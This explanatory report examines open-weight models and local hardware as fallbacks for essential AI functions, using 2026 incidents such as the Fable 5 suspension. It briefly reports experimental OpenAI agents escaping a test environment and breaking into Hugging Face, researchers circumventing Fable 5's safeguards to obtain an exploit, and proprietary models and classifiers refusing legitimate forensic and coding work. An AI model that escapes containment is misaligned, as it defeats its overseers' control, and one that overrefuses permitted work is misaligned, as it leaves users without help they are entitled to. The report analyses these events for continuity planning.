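# Open-weight models and local hardware as a fallback for essential AI functions

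## What an AI fallback is and what it consists of

An AI fallback is a replacement that an organisation keeps ready in case the AI model it normally uses stops working or there is good reason not to rely on it. The replacement can be another company's service or a model that the organisation has downloaded and runs on its own machines. Running its own model leaves the organisation least dependent on outside companies. Organisations want fallbacks for the same reason hospitals keep diesel generators, which is to keep essential services running when the usual supply fails. Fallbacks also matter for AI safety, because people who cannot do without an AI system will hesitate to switch it off, even when they suspect something is wrong with it.

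Suppose a hospital receives two thousand referral letters, test results and discharge notes every day. An AI model on its developer's servers reads each one, marks how urgent it is and sends it to the right clinic. One morning, every request to the model returns an error. Nothing inside the hospital has broken, but by noon a letter about a suspected tumour is in a pile of routine ones.

A hospital that has planned for losing its usual model has identified triage of incoming letters as an *essential function*, a task whose interruption would cause serious harm within a stated time (here perhaps four hours). It has also written down a *minimum service level*, the lowest accuracy, speed and volume at which the function still does its job. The fallback only has to meet this minimum, which can be well below what the usual model delivers. For example, a hospital that normally gets a summary with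 each letter can manage without summaries for a week, as long as urgent letters are still ranked first within the hour. Moving the function from the usual model to the fallback is called the *switchover*.

A fallback may be needed when an AI service goes down. It may also be needed when the service keeps running but its users have reason not to rely on it, perhaps because someone has tampered with it. This is *loss of trust*, and it produces no error message. A service that is running and trusted may also refuse a task. That happened in July 2026, after experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models for download. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), leading proprietary models refused to analyse the attack logs because their guardrails mistook the forensic work for hacking. Hugging Face's responders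 turned to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works for Reflection, which develops such models, so he has an interest in its conclusion, but the episode is at least a real case of switching to a fallback during an emergency.

### The parts of a fallback

A hospital's AI fallback consists of a model's weights, software to run them, hardware, connections to the hospital's own data and tools, and people who can operate the system. Downloading the model is the quickest part of setting it up.

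A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training, stored as a set of very large files. Once a developer has published them, nobody can recall them. The World Economic Forum article counts this among the risks of openness, but it also makes open weights attractive as a fallback, because a copy on the hospital's own disks keeps working whatever happens to the developer. Users of a service have no such assurance, even in normal times. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest top model, as guaranteed against retirement for one year from its release. The hospital does need to download its copy before a failure. According to an analyst in Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026), the practical route to a downloadable model for most enterprises is through Hugging Face, so a hospital that plans to download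 on the day of the failure also depends on that company.

A model's weights need a program that loads them into memory, takes in requests and returns answers. Running a trained model to produce output is called *inference*. The two most popular inference programs are SGLang and vLLM, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, the successor to the model in the July incident, gives the commands for starting a vLLM server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Software that the hospital wrote for a commercial service can therefore send requests to a machine in its own basement in much the same way.

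That machine is *local compute*, meaning hardware under the user's own control. It may be on-device (a phone, laptop or workstation) or on-premises (the organisation's own servers). Hardware for the largest models is expensive. Every example in the documentation for Mistral Large 4, a French model, uses eight graphics processors, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

A fallback also includes the model's connections to other systems. The triage model must fetch letters from the document store, look up patient records and write its labels to a queue, and small differences between models can break these links. Fable 5.2, for example, rejects any request that forces it to use a tool, which TecAdmin lists as a pitfall when upgrading from an older Claude model. Since switching between two models from the same company can break working code, switching to another company's model needs testing.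 Security needs separate attention. *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*, from menow.fr, warns that running a model on one's own servers does not make the deployment safe, because someone still has to manage permissions, data retention and the machines themselves.

Finding someone to run the fallback may be the hardest part. A developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Of about 1,400 respondents asked about obstacles, 27% named infrastructure costs, 24% maintenance, 23% complex deployment and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and has a motive to blame tooling rather than the models, but the ranking comes from the respondents. A hospital would have extra work, because closed services usually include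 the paperwork for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

### What "open-weight" promises

A *proprietary model* is one whose parameters only its developer or licensed hosts hold, so users can reach it only through a service. The American flagships of November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 series) are all proprietary. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

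The term "open-source" implies more disclosure than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, asks AI developers to describe their training data as well. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none did. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is typical. Its weights are free to download, but Amazon keeps the training data and code, according to the International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026). A Swiss public consortium has shown that fuller disclosure is possible by publishing a model with its data and training code. Users of an ordinary open-weight model can run, test and adapt it, but they cannot rebuild it or find out what it was trained on.

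Licences also restrict some of this freedom. A group that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Amazon before it can offer Ergo. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes a similar threshold for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Mistral requires a commercial licence from firms that sell Large 4 as a service. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai provides for a security review of some large hosts of GLM-5.3, though the smaller *GLM-5.3-Flash* has the permissive MIT licence. These clauses hardly affect a hospital that runs its own copy for its own letters, but they matter more to one that wants to rent the model from a cloud company, because they give the developer some say over who may host it.

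A planner can count only on model weights that are already downloaded, because developers may delay a promised release or keep a new model closed. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held the weights back for two weeks because the model had become better at finding security holes than the company had planned. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) adds that the announced release date passed without the weights. Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes many downloadable models, kept its Qwen4-Max closed in November.

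### Tokens, parameters and quantisation

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Providers charge by the million tokens, and engineers measure speed in tokens per second.

Developers give two sizes for most large models because these are mixtures of experts: networks divided into many specialised parts, of which only a few work at any moment. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four of them, plus one shared expert, at each step. About 52 billion of its roughly 1,050 billion parameters therefore take part in producing a given token, and these are its *active parameters*. They govern speed. The total governs memory, since the next token may call on any of the experts. (Large 4 also appears in the press with 49 billion active parameters; KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains that the higher figure includes the embeddings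 and the output layer, where text enters and leaves the network.)

*Quantisation* means storing each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory but reduces quality somewhat. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at four. Small models can be compressed enough to run on a laptop. In November 2026 the company PrismML cut Qwen3.8 27B to 5.9 gigabytes, and the compressed model fixed a software bug offline in a run of 180 tool calls, according to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026). PrismML ran the demonstration itself, and the compressed model still scores below the original.

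### From rented service to own device

The simplest fallback is an account with another proprietary provider. It needs no hardware and protects against problems at a single company, such as an outage, a price rise or a withdrawn model. It does little against problems that affect several companies at once. The World Economic Forum article cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88% of production use among American enterprises, so if one failed, its customers would mostly crowd onto the other two. The Hugging Face responders also met refusals from more than one leading model.

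A *hosted open-weight model*, which runs on a cloud company's hardware, gives the user more independence. Amazon rents out Ergo in this way through its Bedrock service. If the developer withdraws the service or changes its terms, the user can look for another company to host the same files, within the limits of the licence. The cloud company and the internet connection remain points of failure. Other hosts may also not match Amazon's speed. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports Amazon's figure of more than 400 tokens per second on its own Trainium3 chips, for which Amazon optimised the model.

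With the model on its own premises, the hospital can keep sorting letters without its cloud provider or internet connection, and patient data need not leave the building. But it takes on risks that it used to pay others to handle, such as a processor burning out or twice the usual post arriving on a Monday. It also has to buy the machines before the emergency.

On-device models also protect against the loss of the organisation's own servers or network. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without any signal. Such models are small and suit narrow tasks. A clerk with a laptop might still use one to sort letters one at a time, which is better than letting them pile up. A hospital can keep several of these arrangements at once, with a second provider for a short outage and its own server for a long one. None of them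 can fix a fault in the model's weights, because every copy of the model contains it.

### The open-weight models of late 2026

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, and Ergo was the leading American one. Their *lag*, the time between a proprietary model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it, was about two months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and about six for Ergo, measured to the day each model's weights came out. Both are very large. Other models are small enough for a single server or workstation, and GLM-5.3-Flash, whose size is reported in The Geek's *Китайская Z.ai открыла веса мощной ИИ-модели GLM-5.3*, falls between the two groups.

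| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters | Source for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active | Metro Libre |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | 1.1 trillion, 55 billion active | Business Standard |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | France | 1.05 trillion, 52 billion active | menow.fr |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 744 billion, 40 billion active | ilsoftware.it |
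| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | China | 320 billion, 18 billion active | The Geek |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 27 billion | HeadTopics |

Other Chinese model families are DeepSeek V4, whose recent members include V4.1 Flash, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6. The American ones are Google's Gemma, which includes a 31-billion-parameter model; Meta's Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open; Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra; and Thinking Machines' Inkling models. The list goes out of date quickly; for example, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July and had published the weights of its successor by early November.

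Open-weight models are also less varied than they look. A model's *lineage* is the set of models, data and methods it descends from, including any outputs of other models used in its training. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) notes that the American model Inkling largely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3 and that its later training began with text generated by Kimi K2.5. Both of those models are Chinese, so an organisation that wants two unrelated models cannot rely on choosing them from different countries. By its own account, Mistral has trained a model from scratch on European infrastructure.

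### What a fallback must satisfy

The conditions build on one another, so it is pointless to price servers for a model that cannot tell an urgent letter from a routine one.

1. The organisation has decided which failures it is preparing for and which functions must continue, and has set a minimum service level for each.
2. The fallback model reaches that level on those functions. Its rank on general tests matters less.
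3. The organisation has hardware with enough memory and speed for the volume of work.
4. Enough hardware exists for everyone who would need it at once. A hospital that counts on renting servers in a crisis will be bidding against banks with the same plan.
5. The fallback itself deserves trust, and its lineage has not passed on to it the fault that drove users from the first model.
6. The switchover works within the stated time, and still works a year after the first rehearsal. Counterpoint Research advises companies to secure and validate their weights, keep the inference software portable, maintain substitutes and work out the cost of a forced move before a model becomes embedded in their systems.

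## Choosing which failures to plan for and which functions must continue

The fallback a hospital needs depends on how its AI service fails. In an *outage*, the service stops for some hours while the provider repairs it, and a second provider or a few extra staff can usually handle the urgent work. In a *withdrawal*, a developer or a government takes the model away for days, weeks or permanently, so the replacement has to be good enough for sustained use. In a *loss of trust*, the service still runs, but the hospital can no longer rely on its output. The hospital then needs someone with the authority to switch it off, a replacement without the same fault, and a way to recheck the suspect model's earlier work.

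### Outages

Providers usually state reliability as the percentage of time a service works. A figure of 99.5% allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. A hospital that can leave letters unsorted for four hours would have little trouble if that downtime came in half-hour interruptions, but a single outage of almost two days would be serious. A planner therefore learns more from the longest outage in a provider's record than from its average uptime, and should also count the hours when the service ran too slowly to keep up with incoming letters.

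An account with a second AI company helps only if the two services fail separately. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes how a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. An outage like this can cut off access to an AI model even when the model itself is working. A hospital that pays two AI companies should find out whether both rely on the same network or cloud company.

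Every outage also leaves a backlog. If 2,000 letters arrive evenly over a ten-hour day, 800 are waiting after a four-hour outage, and more arrive while staff work through them. The minimum service level for volume has to allow for both the backlog and the new letters.

### Withdrawals, with and without notice

Developers routinely retire old models, usually with months of warning. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes a typical case. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI told customers that GPT-5, o3 and several related models would shut down on 11 December, after which requests to them will return an error. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) stop working the same day, so a hospital that spent months training one on its referral rules would have to start again with another model.

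Some of Google's model retirements are easier to miss. From 1 December 2026, Google redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's software keeps working, but the answers, speed and price change. If the hospital had tested only the old model on its letters, an untested one would now be sorting them, and staff would have received no error message.

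Commercial disputes can also end access. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a coding program that offers several companies' models, in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models there on 12 November. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. The eleven weeks of notice were the most that the contract provided for. Cursor still offered Claude and other models, and co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, as The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reported. Users could also connect a personal OpenAI account, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) noted that this would restore chat but not autocomplete or background agents, so part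 of the function would be lost even though the model was still available.

*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended access past 12 November instead of cutting it off, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor had changed its name to Grok Build by then. A team that moved its work in October would have kept its access by doing nothing, but no team could have known that in September. This is a good reason to prepare a replacement that costs little to keep if the threat passes.

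### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's customers had almost no notice in June 2026. On Tuesday 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's order to their report.

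Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular AI model.

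Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published a log of the shutdown from a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 pm. At 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, the script received an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model.

Changing the model's name in a program takes seconds, but getting approval for the change may take longer. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their validation procedures, data-handling rules, promises to customers and sector regulations before sending work to another model. A hospital that starts those checks on a Friday night will probably still be doing them on Monday. It can avoid this delay by approving a substitute model in advance.

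The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, according to 9to5Mac. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, with customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds following later. The restored service was slightly different because Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic said the classifier also stopped more harmless coding requests than before and passed them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained of blocked biology questions. An organisation that plans to wait for the old model should expect to retest it when it returns.

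The episode was a mild test of fallbacks. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that most enterprises had not yet built anything important on it. Users had managed without it the week before, and every other Claude model stayed available, so they could switch to the same company's next best model.

Losing a whole provider is harder, and it has already happened to some customers. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that the Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use any Anthropic product. A rival's newest model is not always open to new customers either. Shortly after the Fable order, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer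 for GPT-5.6, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes that rollout as limited to vetted partners. By the start of July the government had restricted the top models of two leading companies.

### Where Fable's users went

Most of the users whose work is visible followed the error message's advice. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line naming the model to a developer's work, and Hua searched for that line in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the public site GitHub. Before the suspension, 82.3% of the group's labelled pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 74.6% named Opus 4.8, and after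 Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% named it. These percentages exclude work with GPT-5.5 or open-weight models, which carries no Claude label.

Evidence of moves to open-weight models comes mainly from OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models and reports how much text each one handles. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compared OpenRouter's weekly figures for June and concluded that Z.ai's GLM models took most of the share Anthropic lost. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's launch to 17.6% in the last week of the month, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7%.

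The article's own numbers make that conclusion doubtful. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the suspension, at a tenth of Fable's price, and a new cheap model attracts users in any month. The daily figures fit the release better than the suspension. An earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.1, was available on OpenRouter all along, and if people had been fleeing from Fable, its traffic should have risen at once. Instead it fell below its usual 63 billion tokens a day from 13 to 15 June. It jumped to 231 billion only on 16 June, the day that Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. (Those 63 billion tokens also mean that GLM's share in early June was between 1% and 2%, not zero.)

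Anthropic's traffic grew from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable's launch (19.1% of about 24 trillion) to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, when Fable was still suspended. Its share shrank because total traffic grew faster.

A longer decline in the American companies' share had little to do with Fable. According to Dawn, the combined share of OpenRouter's usage held by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. The weekly figures in *Quantitative Analysis* add up to 33% already in the first week of June, before Fable existed. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, likewise found Chinese companies' models in the top four places in the week of the directive.

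Some developers probably replaced Fable 5 with GLM-5.2, and the suspension made many more consider it. Dawn quotes Haitham Mengad, the founder of a music start-up, who compared losing Fable to losing a drug and called the episode "a powerful moment" for open-source models. OpenRouter's figures cover only models that companies host for others, so they cannot show whether anyone moved to their own hardware.

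Moving to a Chinese open-weight model also exchanges one political risk for another. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that two committees of the US House of Representatives have proposed banning such models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, and that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing the models out. Cursor had built one of its coding models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Under such a ban, a federal hospital could have a working copy of Kimi on its disks but not be allowed to run it. For similar reasons, Forrester warned American companies against simply fleeing to a foreign supplier, though it also told them to keep exploring models that they can run locally.

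### When the model keeps answering

Suppose the hospital learns that someone may have tampered with its triage model a month ago. The model has ranked about 60,000 letters since then. Rechecking them at a minute each would take 1,000 hours, or a full week's work for 25 people, and the hospital would still have to sort new letters. An outage does not require this rechecking, because a model that returns errors instead of rankings does not mark a suspected tumour as routine.

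Before the hospital can switch to a fallback, someone has to decide to stop using the existing service. If the service has failed or the provider has withdrawn it, there is no such decision to make. But if the service is still running and the hospital doubts whether to trust it, the hospital must weigh the delay from switching it off against the suspected harm of continuing to use it. The evidence on the first day is seldom conclusive, and the manager who decides may also be accountable for waiting times. If a replacement is ready, stopping does less harm, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

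The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 has given users a reason to think about this. An agent is a model that uses software tools, for example to run programs or send messages. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's other models kept answering customers' requests. Each customer had to work out what an experimental model's misconduct in a test implied for the released model it was renting.

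The answer depends partly on what the function allows a model to do. A triage model that receives a letter and returns one of three labels can make mistakes, even in a harmful pattern, but it cannot break into other systems. An agent that can change patient records or install software on the hospital's machines could do far more harm. After a report like the one from OpenAI, the hospital would have good reason to suspend such an agent first and let the triage model continue under closer checks.

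A developer can also make deliberate changes that lower a model's quality without causing an error. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 gave degraded answers at launch to questions about building powerful AI models, and calls the practice controversial. Few hospitals ask such questions, but the example shows that a provider can make a model less useful on chosen subjects while it works normally on everything else.

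Preparing for a loss of trust in a model is mostly paperwork. The hospital names a person who may switch the model off, and a deputy for the weekend. It writes down in advance what would justify switching it off, such as a warning from the developer about that particular model, or a rise in errors on fifty letters that staff mix into each day's post and whose correct ranking they already know. It also records which version of which model ranked each letter, so that staff can limit a recheck to the letters a suspect version handled. They can start with those it marked as routine and no doctor has read yet, which may be a small part of the 60,000. Greenberg Traurig recommended a similar record during the Fable suspension, showing when access stopped and what replaced it.

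The hospital also needs a rule for when to go back to the provider's model. Everybody can see when an outage has ended, but if the provider announces that it has fixed a tampered model, the hospital has to check, and the same fifty letters would be a sensible place to start.

### How financial regulators define what must continue

Banks have had to answer similar questions about their computer systems for years, and financial regulators have written rules that address them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, treats a function as critical or important if a disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its compliance with its licence and financial law. An AI model that a bank rents as a service fits DORA's broad definition of an information-technology service.

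Where such a service supports a critical or important function, the bank must have an exit strategy, a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting the business or lowering the quality of service to clients. The plan must identify alternatives and cover both the supplier's failure and a decline in the quality of its service. Banks must also consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace before they sign a contract.

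An exit strategy alone would not have helped much on the evening of 12 June, because such plans usually assume an orderly move over weeks or months. DORA separately requires firms to have continuity plans for sudden disruption and to test them at least once a year. A fallback model belongs in both the exit strategy and the continuity plan, because it has to start quickly and may have to do the work until the bank has moved to a permanent replacement.

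The United Kingdom's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, require firms to identify their *important business services*, which are services to outsiders whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the firm's soundness or the stability of the financial system. For each service, the firm sets an *impact tolerance*, the greatest disruption it can accept. The firm must express this as a length of time and may add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. Since March 2025, firms have had to show that they can stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The Financial Conduct Authority's suggested scenarios include the loss of a supplier's service, which is close to a withdrawal, and the corruption or manipulation of important data, which is close to a loss of trust.

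Two features of the British method apply well to AI. First, it defines a service by what the customer receives. Describing an essential function as "the model ranks letters" makes the model essential by definition, while "a patient with a suspected tumour gets an appointment in time" allows for a nurse with a list of warning signs to do the work instead. Second, the firm assumes the disruption has happened and asks how long it could tolerate it, so nobody has to estimate the probability of another export-control order.

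The tolerance has to cover the entire interruption. If the hospital allows four hours, and staff take one hour to notice the failure, another to decide and half an hour to switch, they have ninety minutes left to work through the letters that have piled up. When the failure is a loss of trust in the model, the harm starts with the first bad ranking, possibly weeks before anyone notices. The time limit for switching over therefore protects only future patients, and regular checks on the model's output do more to protect the earlier ones.

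An organisation has to find out where it uses AI before it sets these numbers. Forrester points out that suppliers build models into their products, so a hospital may depend on a model it never bought, for example inside its appointment software. Forrester recommends asking each supplier which models its products contain and whether it has tested a fallback.

### Four functions

The table applies this method to four kinds of work that organisations now give to AI models. The values are illustrative, and a hospital or bank would substitute its own.

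| Function | Minimum service level | Tolerable interruption | What people or older software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical documentation | A correct note, checked by the clinician, before the next person treats the patient | About an hour in emergency care; until the end of the day in an outpatient clinic | Clinicians type or dictate notes and see fewer patients |
| Fraud screening | A risk score for each payment before release, and no more alerts than staff can review | Seconds to minutes for scoring; about a day for reviewing alerts | Rules and statistical models score payments; staff review alerts |
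| Software maintenance | A tested repair for any serious fault or security hole, while new features wait | Hours for a failed essential system; a few days for an urgent security repair | Programmers do it, if they still know the code |
| Cyber defence | Watch over all essential systems, and containment of an intrusion before it spreads | Minutes for monitoring; hours for investigation; days for searching code for flaws | Scanners, detection rules and analysts cover known attacks |

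In clinical documentation, a model listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The note is essential because the next doctor relies on it for allergies and doses, but doctors can write it without the model. If a doctor sees twenty patients a day and each note takes five minutes longer by hand, the clinic loses 100 minutes of that doctor's time a day. A hospital that has used the model to shorten its working day can absorb that for a while, but one that has filled the time with extra appointments must cancel some of them. Doctors can therefore write notes by hand for a day or two, but this becomes harder to sustain if the model is withdrawn for months.

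A fallback for transcription should be comparatively easy to find. OpenAI plans to retire whisper-1, its older speech-to-text service, in February 2027, according to TecAdmin. But OpenAI published the weights of the Whisper models years ago, so a clinic can keep using them on its own computer after that. The clinic would still need a language model, or a person, to turn the transcript into a note.

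Fraud screening has to work much faster. European rules require an instant euro payment to arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for a person to review it. Reviewing a million payments a day at thirty seconds each would also take more than a thousand full-time staff. When scoring fails, the bank must either let payments through unchecked or stop them, and both harm customers within minutes. Banks did this work with fixed rules and statistical models long before the current AI systems, and a bank that still has that software can fall back on it. A large language model is more useful afterwards, for summarising an alert or drafting a report to the authorities, and staff can take over that work for a day or so before the backlog becomes dangerous. The bank's main task is therefore to keep the older software up to date, because fraudsters change their methods and a system left unused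 for two years will miss the new ones.

Hua used the Fable suspension as a natural experiment in software maintenance, comparing 297 Fable users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within seven days by only 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may well be zero. The estimate is small even though Fable 5 scores 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models solve programming problems taken largely from real projects. The Fable users did not slow down during the suspension either, opening 5.0 pull requests a day each, compared with 4.8 before the launch.

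However, whether a pull request gets merged is a crude measure of its quality. When Hua examined 2,019 of the pull requests, the developers who wrote them had merged 95%, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A careless repair therefore counts as a success if the developer who wrote it accepts it. The Fable users were also already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged before the launch, so a better model could not have raised the rate much. For planning, the preprint does support the modest claim that developers could switch to a model that scores about eleven benchmark points lower and keep up their usual flow of work. It offers no evidence about how they would manage with a much weaker model or with none.

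Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was an earlier case in which developers had to work without AI. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output, and less experienced developers improved. But their study covered a short period, and the chatbots of 2023 did much less of a programmer's work than the agents of 2026. The result probably reflects how little developers depended on AI then more than how well they would cope without it today.

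Cyber defence is the function for which people have most openly said they depend on AI. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about a hundred security leaders asked the US government to reverse the suspension, arguing that it disarmed defenders. Their concern is plausible because the minimum level of cyber defence depends partly on what attackers can do, whereas an organisation sets its own minimum for other functions. If attackers use a model that finds flaws in an afternoon, a defender whose tools take a month has fallen below the minimum, even if those tools were excellent last year.

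Anthropic published test results that suggest otherwise. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic wanted the controls lifted, so it had an interest in showing that Fable's abilities were common. The tests also covered only the flaws in one report. They suggest that an open-weight model can do some routine defensive work, but they don't show whether it could find the harder flaws that the security leaders wanted Fable or Mythos to find.

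Another reason for defenders to prepare their own model is that proprietary models may refuse the work. Hugging Face's responders encountered such refusals in July. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 has a deliberate safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are probably harmless. A refusal during an attack can leave a security team without the model when the team most needs it, just as an outage would.

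There is therefore little evidence that any essential function can no longer run without a leading model. The security leaders' letter is a statement by experts with a stake in the issue, not a measurement. Mengad's remark about the drug describes how one founder felt after three days with a product. There is even less evidence for hospitals and banks, since neither the Fable suspension nor the Cursor dispute took away every leading model at once. The lack of visible harm in those cases is weak evidence that essential functions can run without leading models, because users still had access to another good proprietary model.

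An organisation can gather better evidence about its own reliance on a model by deliberately switching it off. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* reports a small study in which knowledge workers went without language models for four days and described their experiences in diaries and interviews. Its premise is that people notice how much they rely on a technology only when it breaks down. A hospital could try the same in one clinic, with the model on standby in case a patient is at risk. The trial should include staff who joined after the model was introduced, because they may never have sorted letters by hand.

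## Measuring how far open-weight models trail

When Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, its users could switch to another proprietary model that was nearly as good. A hospital that switches to an open-weight model may have to accept a bigger drop in quality. People usually describe that drop as a lag in months, and estimates from 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months. The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different tests and rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

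### How to calculate a lag

The most direct method uses *benchmarks*, which are standard tests for AI models. An analyst marks thresholds on a benchmark, for example at every 5% of the maximum score. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first proprietary model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, so the lag at each was 4.3 months.

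In spring 2026, WeirdML's developers, who run a test of machine-learning programming, collected about 110 such readings from 17 benchmarks. By then, open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so each reading required a judgement about whether an untested model would have crossed the threshold earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the developers overruled some.

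The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score that estimates a model's general ability, allowing for how hard each benchmark is. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best proprietary model had not been significantly better. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months. The gap in ECI scores averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

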